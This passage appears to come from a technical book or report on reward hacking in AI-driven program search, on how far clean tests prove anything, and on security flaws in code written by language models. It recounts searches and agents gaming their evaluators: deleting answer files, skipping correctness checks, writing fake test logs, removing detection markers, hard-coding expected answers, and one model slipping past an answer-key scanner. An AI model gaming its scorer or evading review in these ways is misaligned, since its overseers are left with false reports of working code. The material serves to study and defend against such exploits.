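Evaluators contain mistakes like any other code. Most software mistakes do damage only when someone happens to run into them, but a program search tends to find the mistakes in its evaluator, because a program that benefits from one scores higher than it should and the search keeps the highest scorers. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent or understanding in the program, and some of the oldest examples came from random changes to code.

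### Why selection finds evaluator errors

A candidate's score has two parts:

measured score = true quality + evaluator error.

A program's score is the sum of its true quality and the scoring code's error, and the search can observe only the total. The error is close to zero for most candidates, but a high total can come from either part. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that some have a large error in their favour.

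If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search that tries 10,000 independent candidates will produce about ten exploits on average. The chance that it produces none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If the true quality of all candidates, including exploits, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the flaw adds 5 points to an exploit's score, the best program that doesn't exploit the flaw will score about 3.9 and the best exploit about 6.5. The search will then return the exploit, whose true quality is only about 1.5, instead of the program whose true quality is 3.9.

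An evaluator can seem sound in a short trial run and still fail in the full search. A trial of 100 candidates, the default limit in Google's service, has under a 10% chance of producing even one such exploit.

Real candidates are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Once an exploit scores well, the search builds on it and produces many more like it. Before then, candidates may be so similar that none of them exploits the flaw. A language model may also propose a well-known trick far more often than one time in 1,000.

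Random noise is the mildest kind of evaluator error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Google DeepMind for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. A design's score varies with the random starting point of its training, and the team believes that lucky starting points produced a large early improvement. The winning designs beat the original on separate test data, but by less than they had during the search.

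If 2,500 programs are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the luckiest will score about 3.5 points too high. Averaging four runs of each program halves the noise and reduces the excess to about 1.75 points. Kramár and colleagues likewise ran each candidate from several starting points. But a flaw in the evaluator adds the same bonus on every run, so averaging does not remove it.

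### What searches have returned

GenProg, a system from the late 2000s, used genetic programming to repair bugs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes several of its failed repairs. In one experiment, researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg returned a program that always produced an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although the researchers could see from the code that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the evaluator gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and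 so used almost none.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's work. One problem concerned equal distances between the corners of a polygon. Computers store most distances only approximately, so the evaluator accepted two distances as equal if they differed by less than a set tolerance. The tolerance was too loose, and AlphaEvolve exploited it instead of solving the problem. Suppose, for example, that the tolerance is 0.001 and a polygon has four corners within 0.0001 of one another. From any other corner, all four will count as equally far away. Using exact arithmetic in the evaluator removes the need for a tolerance.

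In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster versions of the low-level code that runs on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that the system's programs were often 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Because Sakana had published the code, outside programmers could soon rerun some of the programs, and one found that a supposedly very fast program was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results, and that it had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened its evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

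The Darwin Gödel Machine searches over the code of AI agents. Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report that one agent wrote a log showing that its tests had passed, although it had never run them. The log stayed in the text that the agent's language model was reading, and the model then treated it as proof that the code worked. This was an ordinary language-model error and did not exploit the evaluator. The researchers then asked the system to fix the fault and scored its attempts with a check that relied on special markers in the logs. One resulting agent did exploit this check, getting a perfect score by removing the markers the check needed to detect the fault. The researchers found this because the system records every change to every agent.

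Kramár and colleagues found an exploit in a second AlphaEvolve search, which looked for a better prompt for writing attacks to test the probes. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the language model, and the evaluator counted the missing replies as successful attacks. The team mitigated the problem by counting missing replies as failed attacks. They report that surprises like this were common.

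Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran open-source program searches on ten problems from research on computer systems and describe exploits in four of them:

- In a search for better teams of AI agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the whole task.
- One task was to spread the parts of a large language model, known as experts, evenly over many processors. The search achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts.
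- A program that assigns models to processors had to respect a limit on memory. The search deleted the variable that held the limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on.
- A program for copying data between cloud providers cut costs by 90% by leaving some of the data unsent.

### How exploits spread and reach users

A false score also affects the rest of the search, because high-scoring programs become the parents of later candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) describe Vesper, a program search they built at the Japanese company NEC. Vesper has five islands with at most five programs each. In 70% of rounds, it draws the parent from the top 20% by score. On a full island that is a single program, so an exploit in first place would be the parent of about 70% of the new candidates there.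 After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the top-scoring programs to neighbouring islands, so an exploit could reach all five islands after two rounds of copying.

The system can also include an exploit in later prompts, with its high score and a request to do better. The model may then write cleaner or more extreme versions of the same exploit, using up the search budget without making progress on the real problem.

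The exploit may go into use if people keep the program itself and not just a mathematical object it produced. The consequences then depend on what the evaluator failed to measure. The data-copying program found by Cheng and colleagues would save money in production but leave some destinations without part of their data. The program without a memory limit could assign more models to a processor than its memory can hold. Users of GenProg's sorting program would lose their data every time they ran it.

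Some exploits do damage during scoring, before a program has been selected. The long attack prompts crashed real servers, and GenProg's candidate deleted real files. In both cases, the damage was a side effect of a way to get a high score, and the evaluator did not penalize it.

A program can also fail on new inputs because its tests covered too little, without exploiting the code that scores it. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, because more tests of the same kind may help such a program but would not have stopped GenProg from returning empty lists.

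### Google's guidance

Google Cloud's advice page *Reward hacking prevention* begins with three risks. When a score is a weighted sum of several parts, AlphaEvolve may increase the easiest part and ignore the rest. When the score includes a penalty for breaking a constraint, AlphaEvolve may break it anyway because the gain in score exceeds the penalty. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return a falsely high score, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data.

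If the penalty for breaking a rule is too small, a program can score higher by breaking it. Suppose a delivery planner earns one point for every minute it saves and loses *w* points for every parcel it fails to deliver. If leaving out one distant parcel saves 30 minutes, the planner gains 10 points when *w* is 20 and loses 20 points when *w* is 50. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if the behaviour continues, an explicit statement in the prompt that such solutions are invalid. It also suggests two or three trial runs to set the weights in a weighted sum. These runs can reveal a badly chosen weight, because it affects nearly every candidate, but are less likely to reveal a rare exploit.

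A second page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, complicates this advice. It recommends expressing even hard constraints as penalties that shrink as a solution gets closer to being valid, because a plain pass or fail gives the search too little information. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend giving invalid programs reduced scores instead of zero, since they may contain useful ideas. Graded penalties help the search, but they also create the trade-off between score and validity that the page on reward hacking warns about. A customer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by using graded penalties during the search and then rejecting any winner that breaks a constraint.

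The page on reward hacking also lists general checks, and each leaves a gap:

| Check | What it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that use certain Python names, such as `os`, `sys`, `eval` and `getattr` | Direct access to the operating system or to other code | Exploits in ordinary code, such as returning an empty list. Python's `open`, which can erase a file's contents, is not on the list |
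| Compare the code outside the editable blocks with the original | Edits to limits or scoring rules | Changes a program makes to variables in memory while it runs |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Programs that score well through lucky random output | Any exploit that works the same way every time |
| Flag programs that finish in microseconds | Programs that return stored answers | Programs that store only the hardest answers and compute the rest |
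| Keep the scoring code in a file the language model can't see | Exploits the model writes after reading the scoring code | Exploits found by trial and error |

Hiding the scoring code would have made no difference to GenProg, which changed programs at random and never read its evaluator. When a model writes the programs, leaving the scoring code out of its prompt may not hide it from the candidate program. The file may still be on the disk where the candidate runs, and the candidate can open it unless a sandbox prevents this.

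The speed check can also reject good programs. Borg's formula for ranking machines consists of a few additions and divisions, which a processor completes in well under a microsecond. A customer searching for simple formulas would have to set the threshold carefully or drop the check.

To deal with leaked test data and numerical tricks, Google Cloud recommends fixing the random seeds, so that every candidate faces the same inputs, and then testing the winner on data that the search never used. This test is necessary partly because a program that happens to suit the fixed inputs keeps its advantage throughout the search. Google Cloud publishes no figures on how many exploits any of these measures prevents.

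### Limiting what a search can change

Cheng and colleagues found that letting a search rewrite an entire file made exploits more frequent and more subtle than limiting it to small edits in marked blocks. The deleted memory limit and the unsent data both came from runs that allowed full rewrites. If the memory limit had been outside the editable block, the search could not have removed it. The data-copying search was supposed to improve only the function that finds a path through the network, but because it could change the whole file, it could also alter which data the program sent.

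The researchers recommend removing any code that the search has no reason to change, then starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. This advice is plausible, but it is based on their experience with these problems, and they don't report how often each kind of edit led to exploitation. It also wouldn't prevent every case they describe. A load balancer decides how many copies each expert gets, so it can leave 97% of experts with no copies without changing any code outside its own function. The researchers stopped this exploit by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

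Another approach lets the search edit everything but ignores some of the edits. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) applied program search to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. An easy way to win would be to change the data or the formula that measures accuracy, so the evaluator replaces both with its own versions when it runs a candidate program. It also prevents changes to the rules that determine which parts of a text the model can use for each prediction.

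The search lowered the best training time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method rules out real improvements to the accuracy formula along with fraudulent ones. They accept this because automatically checking whether two formulas are equivalent is a separate problem, which they leave to future work. They don't report how many candidates tried to change the protected parts, so the benefit of the protection is unknown.

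### Review by a second agent

In Vesper, coding agents write the candidate programs. These agents are language-model systems that can read files, run programs and correct their own errors, and each works on a copy of the project that includes the evaluation code. After a candidate is scored, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper does not use flagged candidates as parents for new ones.

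Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on a standard problem, placing 26 circles without overlap in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known answer is about 2.636. When a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wrote the programs without review, the search recorded scores above 10 billion. With review, the second agent flagged 7.8% of the programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs written by a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the gap between 7.8% and 16.6% may be chance.

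The paper claims that review improved the stronger model's best result, but its results table doesn't support this. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without review. With the database, it was 2.63110 with review and 2.63599 without. Review also used part of the fixed budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs.

The unreviewed runs did so well partly because the researchers excluded every score above 3 before reporting the best one. No valid score could be that high, because the circles can't have a larger total area than the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Few practical problems have such a convenient limit. Even here, an exploit that reported 2.7 would have passed the filter and looked like a major new record, and one that reported 2.6 would have gone unnoticed.

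Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more review, but two models and one problem are limited evidence for that conclusion. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave a range of models programming problems that were easy to cheat on and found no clear trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. Gabor and colleagues warn that this may only mean that newer models can solve these problems honestly and would cheat on harder ones.

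Their study also offers some evidence on how reliable reviewers are, which the Vesper paper does not report. They collected coding agents' solutions to 154 hard problems and asked several language models to pick out the cheats. On the problems with clear rules, GPT-5 missed none of the confirmed cases and raised one false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four. These results are encouraging, but the comparison covered 308 solutions and only 12 confirmed cases. People also checked few of the solutions that no automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

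Review is harder within a search because the reviewer in effect becomes part of the evaluator. Vesper's reviewer flagged 92 programs in an average run. If it catches 90% of exploits, it missed about ten more per run. Those ten keep their false scores and become parents of new programs, which are likely to resemble code the reviewer has already accepted. A reviewer that does well on a random sample of programs may therefore do worse on the programs that survive a long search.

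Gabor and colleagues also evaluated hidden tests of the kind Google Cloud recommends for winning programs, withholding up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agents. On the problems with clear rules, no program that cheated openly, for example by storing the expected answers, passed all the hidden tests. In one other run, an agent tampered with the test script, but its program was correct anyway. Three programs for one problem used shortcuts instead of a general method and still passed every test, because the tests were a poor sample of the possible inputs. Hidden tests added little to what the language-model judges had already found.

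Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. Each agent stored the expected answers in its programs on two to four of these nine problems, but on at most three of the 145 problems with sound tests. Often an agent could pass the faulty tests only by cheating. The same probably applies to program search, where a faulty evaluator can wrongly reject good programs that would otherwise compete with an exploit.

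### Keeping the scorer out of reach

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well language models can improve an AI agent, has the strictest separation between search and scorer. Nine models each spend up to 20 rounds rewriting the code that surrounds a second, fixed model, to make the agent better at web research, office work and general tasks. To diagnose failures, the model doing the rewriting can read the practice tasks, their expected answers and full records of earlier attempts, so it could easily copy the answers into the agent's code.

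Several measures make this difficult or pointless:

1. The rewriting model can change only the agent's code and a scratch area, while the scoring code runs elsewhere.
2. Each evaluation uses a frozen copy of the agent, which receives the task without the answer and works in an empty folder.
3. The final score comes from 448 new tasks, which the agent attempts only after the rewriting has ended.

On those new tasks, the best result was 46.3, compared with 29.7 for the original agent. Copied answers to the practice tasks could not have produced this gain.

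An agent with web access can also find a benchmark's answers online. Huang and colleagues could not block web access because some tasks require it, so they scan the text that reaches the agent for signs of known answer keys and give any affected attempt a score of zero. Because the agent could still disguise what it has found, for instance by encoding it, an AI reviewer reads the complete record of every run. The reviewer found that one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, had evaded the scanner. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero, and MiniMax M3 still came fifth. They do not report how many attempts were affected and did not run the benchmark without its safeguards, so the effect of the separation remains unmeasured.

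This separation would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the answer files, and could have kept Sakana's programs away from the memory they exploited. It would not fix a mistake in the scoring rule. A scorer on another machine would still accept an empty list as sorted, treat nearly equal distances as equal, or count a crashed server as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running a small search first and comparing its results on measures it was not trying to improve. They investigated any gap and corrected the evaluator before running a larger search. They describe this repeated work as a large part of the effort of using AlphaEvolve.

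## Programs that pass their tests and fail in use

A program can fail in use even if it exploits no flaw in its evaluator, because the evaluator tests it on only some of the inputs it will receive. How much those tests prove depends on how many there are and, even more, on where their inputs came from.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from the same source. The program passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3% and *n* at 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees no failures in 100 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. In general, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

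For software that runs constantly, this bound is weak. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, so a scheduler that makes a million decisions a day could get 3,000 of them wrong. Lowering the bound to one wrong decision a day would take three million tests without a failure.

The bound also requires the tester to choose the program before running the tests, but a program search uses the test results to choose it. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that each fail on 3% of inputs. About 48 of them will pass all 100 tests by luck, and the search will return one of these. Its perfect record is no evidence that it is better than the candidates that failed a test. The bound applies again only if the tester runs new tests on the returned program after the search.

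Even new tests are informative only about inputs like the ones they use. The toy evaluator for sorting functions used shuffled lists of 1,000 items. Suppose the search had returned a simple version of quicksort, which takes the first item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part. This needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for a shuffled list. If the list is already in order, one of the two parts is always empty, and the function needs 499,500 comparisons, as many as the selection sort it replaced. People often sort lists that are already in order, but shuffling 1,000 items will practically never produce such a list, so a million more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

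### When 541 tests cover every case

For some small programs, a tester can try every case that matters. The best-known examples come from AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that looked for faster ways to sort very short lists. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned the search into a single-player game and trained AlphaDev to play it by trial and error. According to *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (2026), AlphaDev searched through sequences of low-level processor instructions, tested whether they sorted correctly and measured their efficiency. The learned part of the system thus only proposed candidates, which were validated by running them. Some of the routines went into libc++, a standard library for C++.

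Five 64-bit numbers can take 2^320 combinations of values, so nobody could test a five-item sorting routine on all of them. But if the routine only compares the values with one another and moves them around, only their relative order matters. The lists (3, 8, 1, 9, 4) and (30, 41, 2, 77, 35) are ordered the same way: the third value is the smallest, the first is the next smallest, and so on. Every comparison gives the same result on both lists, so the routine makes the same moves and either sorts both correctly or gets both wrong.

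All five values differ in 120 patterns. Patterns with four, three, two and one distinct values add 240, 150, 30 and 1, for a total of 541. A tester can cover every possible input by running one example of each pattern.

This holds only if the routine does nothing except compare and move its inputs. Someone has to confirm this by reading the instructions, which is feasible for a very short routine. A routine that also checked whether the first value was 1,234,567, and returned the wrong order if so, would almost certainly pass all 541 tests. So would one that counted its calls and failed on the ten-thousandth. The comparisons also have to be consistent. The special value "not a number", which results from operations such as zero divided by zero, is neither less than, equal to nor greater than anything, so the 541 patterns don't cover lists containing it.

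The method soon becomes impractical as lists get longer. A list of 10 values has about 102 million possible patterns, which a computer can still test, but a list of 20 has more than 10^21. For a function that sorts lists of any length, only a proof can cover every input.

Complete tests of correctness also don't show how fast a routine is. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a reply to the DeepMind paper, presented a routine for sorting three items that seemed faster than AlphaDev's. The comparison drew 32,768 cases at random from the 13 patterns that three values can form. AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer, not counting the time spent reading the list of cases. But seven of the 13 patterns contain ties, so more than half the cases had at least two equal values. Ties are much rarer in most real data, so the result might be different there. The figures also come from one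 run with one compiler.

### Searching for inputs that break a program

Most discovered programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, and random tests can miss the rare combinations that break them. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, AIChilles, that searches for those combinations directly. Given an original program *P* that people wrote and a version *P′* that a program search made from it, the tool looks for valid workloads, such as a set of jobs to schedule, on which *P′* does worse than *P*. Because the tool compares the two programs, it doesn't need the best answer, which nobody knows for many scheduling problems.

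On any workload, *P* either ends abnormally or gives a solution of quality *q* in time *t*, using at most *m* of memory. The corresponding results for *P′* are *q′*, *t′* and *m′*. The tool reports a weakness if it finds a single valid workload that meets one of four conditions:

| Type of weakness | Condition | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | *P′* crashes or returns an invalid result, and *P* does not | 7 |
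| Time | *t′* is greater than *F*ₜ × *t* | 25 |
| Memory | *m′* is greater than *F*ₘ × *m* | 11 |
| Solution quality | *q′* is less than *q* | 6 |

The user chooses the factors *F*ₜ and *F*ₘ. Zhou and colleagues don't give the values they used for their counts, so a program with a time weakness in the table could be twice as slow or a hundred times as slow.

The tool first searches the evaluator's code for the settings that describe a workload, such as the number of processors. A language model infers which combinations of settings make sense. For example, if the task is to place language models on processors, each model must fit in one processor's memory. The tool checks the resulting workloads on *P* and revises its rules if *P* fails.

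Four language-model agents then search separately, each for one type of weakness. Zhou and colleagues had found that a single agent tended to discover one crash and keep producing variations of it. The agents alter earlier workloads, and the tool favours versions that change how often *P′* executes each of its lines. The tool counts a weakness only after running both programs, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's assessment of the code.

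Zhou and colleagues applied the tool to 30 programs, one for every combination of five applications, three search frameworks and two language models. The frameworks were OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram, and the models were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each combination they took the program with the highest score, the one that a customer would be most likely to install. The five applications were:

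- ordering database transactions so that they rarely wait for one another
- copying the experts of a large language model so that no processor gets too much work
- sending data to several cloud providers cheaply
- reordering table rows so that a language model can reuse earlier work
- placing several language models on a set of processors.

The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses, about half of them involving excessive running time. The transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had nine, five in running time and four in memory use, while the load balancer from the same framework and model had none. All six model-placement programs had at least one.

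The tool found fewer weaknesses in Engram's programs than in those of the other frameworks, and none in memory or solution quality. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Engram's smaller changes to the original code. But in their manual analysis of the model-placement task, they describe how Engram's program can settle on worse placements than the original does. The tool may therefore have missed a weakness in solution quality.

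Ordinary testing methods did much worse. The four compared were random inputs, repeated small changes to promising inputs, a standard testing library and a single language-model agent. Each had six hours and the workload settings that AIChilles had inferred. All four could find some crashes, but none found a loss of solution quality. Such losses often appear only when several settings take particular values together, so changing one setting at a time does not reveal that a weakness is near.

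### Three ways to fail

The load balancer that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 can crash. It decides how many copies of each expert to run. The original program assigns copies one at a time, recalculating the load per copy before each assignment and giving the next copy to the most overloaded expert.

The new program saves time by handing out copies in batches of up to 20. It calculates the loads once per batch and lists the most heavily loaded experts, up to the number of slots in the batch. With 8 experts and 288 copies to run, the program reaches a batch with 20 slots, but the list has only 8 entries. The program fills eight slots and crashes when it tries to read a ninth entry.

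With 20 or more experts, the list is always long enough. An evaluator could run a million random workloads with that many experts without a failure and put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million. The bound would be correct for those workloads, but the program would still crash on its first batch of 20 for a customer with 8 experts.

Assigning copies in batches can also produce a poor balance without a crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one copy each, and the balancer has three more copies to assign. The original program gives all three to the first expert, whose load per copy falls from 90 to 45, then 30, then 22.5. The batch method lists the experts by load and gives one copy to each, so the first expert still has a load of 45 per copy, twice as much. The assignment is valid and raises no error. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the gap between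 the two programs widened as the number of experts and layers in the model grew.

The time and memory weaknesses mostly came from replacing a simple rule with a search. The original transaction scheduler builds one order, and at each position it tries a small fixed number of the remaining transactions and keeps the best. One AdaEvolve version explores and stores many partial orders at once. It also restarts its count of permitted attempts after every improvement, so its running time has no simple limit. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the memory use of AdaEvolve's scheduler written with Claude Opus 4.6 grows with the square of the number of transactions, so ten times as many transactions would need about a hundred times the memory. The original's memory use grows in proportion to the number of transactions.

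For model placement, OpenEvolve returned a program that looks much like the original and is only 21 lines longer. The original checks each processor once for every model it places. The new version also scans all the other processors each time it checks one. With 100 models and 100 processors, that raises the number of steps from about 10,000 to about a million. Engram's program for the same task has 456 lines, ten times as many as the original, so it is harder to review.

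The system waits while these programs run. A scheduler that spends seconds looking for a better order delays transactions that would have finished in milliseconds, and the delay is worst when the system is busiest. Zhou and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can choose the workload could use it to exhaust the machine.

### How much the 49 weaknesses show

The count of weaknesses is approximate. For each bad workload, the tool identifies the function that accounts for most of the program's activity, and it counts all workloads with the same function as one weakness, using the function as a proxy for a shared cause. Two separate mistakes in one function would count once, and one mistake that slows down two functions could count twice. A language model then writes an explanation of each weakness, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation sometimes describes a symptom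 near the real cause.

The conditions are also very strict. A program that finds better solutions on 999 workloads out of 1,000 and a slightly worse one on the last has a weakness in solution quality. By the same test, the original programs would usually have one too, since most of the new versions beat them on the benchmark. Whether a weakness matters depends on the user. A placement program that takes ten seconds is useless to a company that needs a new placement every second, but fast enough for one that needs a new placement once a day. The paper doesn't estimate how often the bad workloads occur in real systems, so the 49 weaknesses don't give a failure rate.

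The crashes are harder to excuse because the original program handled the same workloads. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the original program and switching to it whenever the new one crashes or exceeds a time limit. When the quality of a solution is quick to measure, as with model placement, the company can run both programs and use the better result.

Most attention in this field still goes to benchmark gains. In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a method that can be added to existing frameworks improves benchmark scores by an average of 20.6% on four of the five applications. Those scores would not reflect any of the failures described above. When Zhou and colleagues told the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram about their findings, the developers acknowledged that a stronger search may optimize harder for whatever the evaluator rewards and so reveal what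 the evaluator leaves out.

### Adding the weakness search to the loop

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, they added a warning about all four types to the model's prompt. The resulting programs still had weaknesses in all five applications, and every type appeared in at least one program.

In the other version, AIChilles examined each candidate for 100 rounds during the search. A candidate with any weakness received a penalty of −100, and the model received the workload that exposed it. The tool found no weaknesses in the five programs that this search returned. The benchmark scores were as follows:

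| Application | Original program | Ordinary search | Warning in the prompt | Penalty in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
| Row reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Cloud data transfer (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

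The penalty cut the gain on model placement from more than 19% to 0% and the gain on transaction scheduling from more than 49% to 3.9%. Most of the original gain may have depended on the weaknesses, such as taking far more time than the original program. The strict conditions may also have rejected useful programs with minor faults. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations because it has no version with milder conditions.

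Load balancing, by contrast, improved under the penalty. This suggests that robustness and a high score do not always conflict, but the paper gives only one score per setting and no range, so the difference could be chance. On cloud data transfer, the ordinary search had not beaten the original.

The clean result for the repaired programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIChilles both rejected bad candidates during the search and checked the final programs. Like Vesper's reviewer, it had become part of the evaluator, so the search would keep programs with faults that AIChilles tends to miss. Checking the final programs with a different tool, or having human testers run their own workloads, would have been a fairer test.

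### Security flaws in code that works

If one input in a trillion gives access to other people's data, an attacker will look for it and then use it every time, so a low failure rate in random tests offers little protection. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates functional correctness (the program gives the intended output for its input) from security correctness, which covers properties such as confidentiality under attack.

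A simple example is a function that should add each message it receives to a log file, one per line. A functional test sends "hello" and checks that the file contains it. But an attacker can send a message containing a line break followed by text that looks like a separate entry. The file then contains a record of something that never happened. The function still matches its description, and it would pass any number of tests that use ordinary messages.

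Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured how often language models write code of this kind. They gave 32 models 119 short programming tasks in five languages and collected 100 answers per task from each model, 380,800 programs in all. The tasks involved operations that can introduce security flaws, but the prompts didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether each program performed its task, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular flaw.

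Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven model families narrowed this gap between working code and secure code over three generations on at least one of the study's measures, but none closed it. The gap for OpenAI's flagship models fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve on that. The share of Google's answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%, but the share of working code that was secure rose too slowly to narrow the gap much on a single attempt.

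The log flaw remained in nearly all the working programs for that task, whichever company had made the model. Some newer models also wrote programs with flaws that earlier ones had avoided. When a task involved searching a text, earlier models wrote a plain search, while newer flagship models from three companies wrote one that let the user supply a complex search pattern. This is more flexible, but certain combinations of pattern and text can keep the computer busy for a very long time.

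Part of the problem is the libraries that the code uses. In tasks that verify a digital signature, 73% of working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the permitted signing method, so almost every Python program specified one. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore recommend including secure library functions in the model's prompt.

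Results are worse on larger tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 186 tasks from real open-source projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. In each task, a coding agent had to add a feature that human programmers had once written insecurely and later repaired. The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%. This means 79.3% of its working solutions had a security flaw, even though the tasks averaged 67 functional tests each.

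One of these flaws was in code that checks passwords for Django, a framework for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password, so the correct answer for them is always no. The secure version still runs a password check for these accounts, so that every refusal takes about the same time. The agent's version returned the answer immediately. An attacker who times the responses can tell these accounts apart from usernames that don't exist and build a list of real users. The agent's version gave the right answer in every case, so a test that checks only the answer can't detect the leak.

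Warnings in the prompt helped little, as in program search. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

The 79.3% figure doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had got wrong the first time, making the original human failure rate 100% by design. The models tested are also more than a year old. In April 2026 results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the leading combination, the Cursor coding tool with GPT-5.5, scored 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for security. Endor Labs sells security products and has an interest in such findings, but other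 measurements have also found security flaws in working code. In BaxBench, a benchmark described in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), real attacks succeeded against around half of the correct web applications that models had written.

A program that passes these security tests may still be vulnerable to inputs or attack methods that they don't include, as *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns about its own tests. The measured rates therefore probably understate how many of the tested programs contain a flaw. But they probably overstate the rate for code in general, because the benchmarks concentrate on tasks where security matters.

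None of these benchmarks tested the winner of a program search. Some winners, such as Borg's formula for ranking machines, handle no logs, passwords or web pages, so they contain little for an attacker to exploit. The risk is higher when a search rewrites low-level code for speed. Such code often checks that an input fits into the memory reserved for it, and the check takes time. If every test input fits, a candidate without the check produces the same outputs slightly faster and scores higher. The search would then favour the insecure version, whereas a code assistant might only write it by accident. An evaluator can counter this by including oversized inputs in its tests and rejecting any candidate that mishandles them.

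## What reading the code can and cannot reveal

Tests cover only some of a program's inputs, but someone who reads the code can sometimes draw conclusions about all of them. For example, many programmers reading a simple quicksort would notice within a minute that it is slow on a list already in order, which testing it on a million shuffled lists would not reveal. Reading works less well when there is too much code, or when part of the program's behaviour comes from outside the code being read.

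### Programs short enough to read

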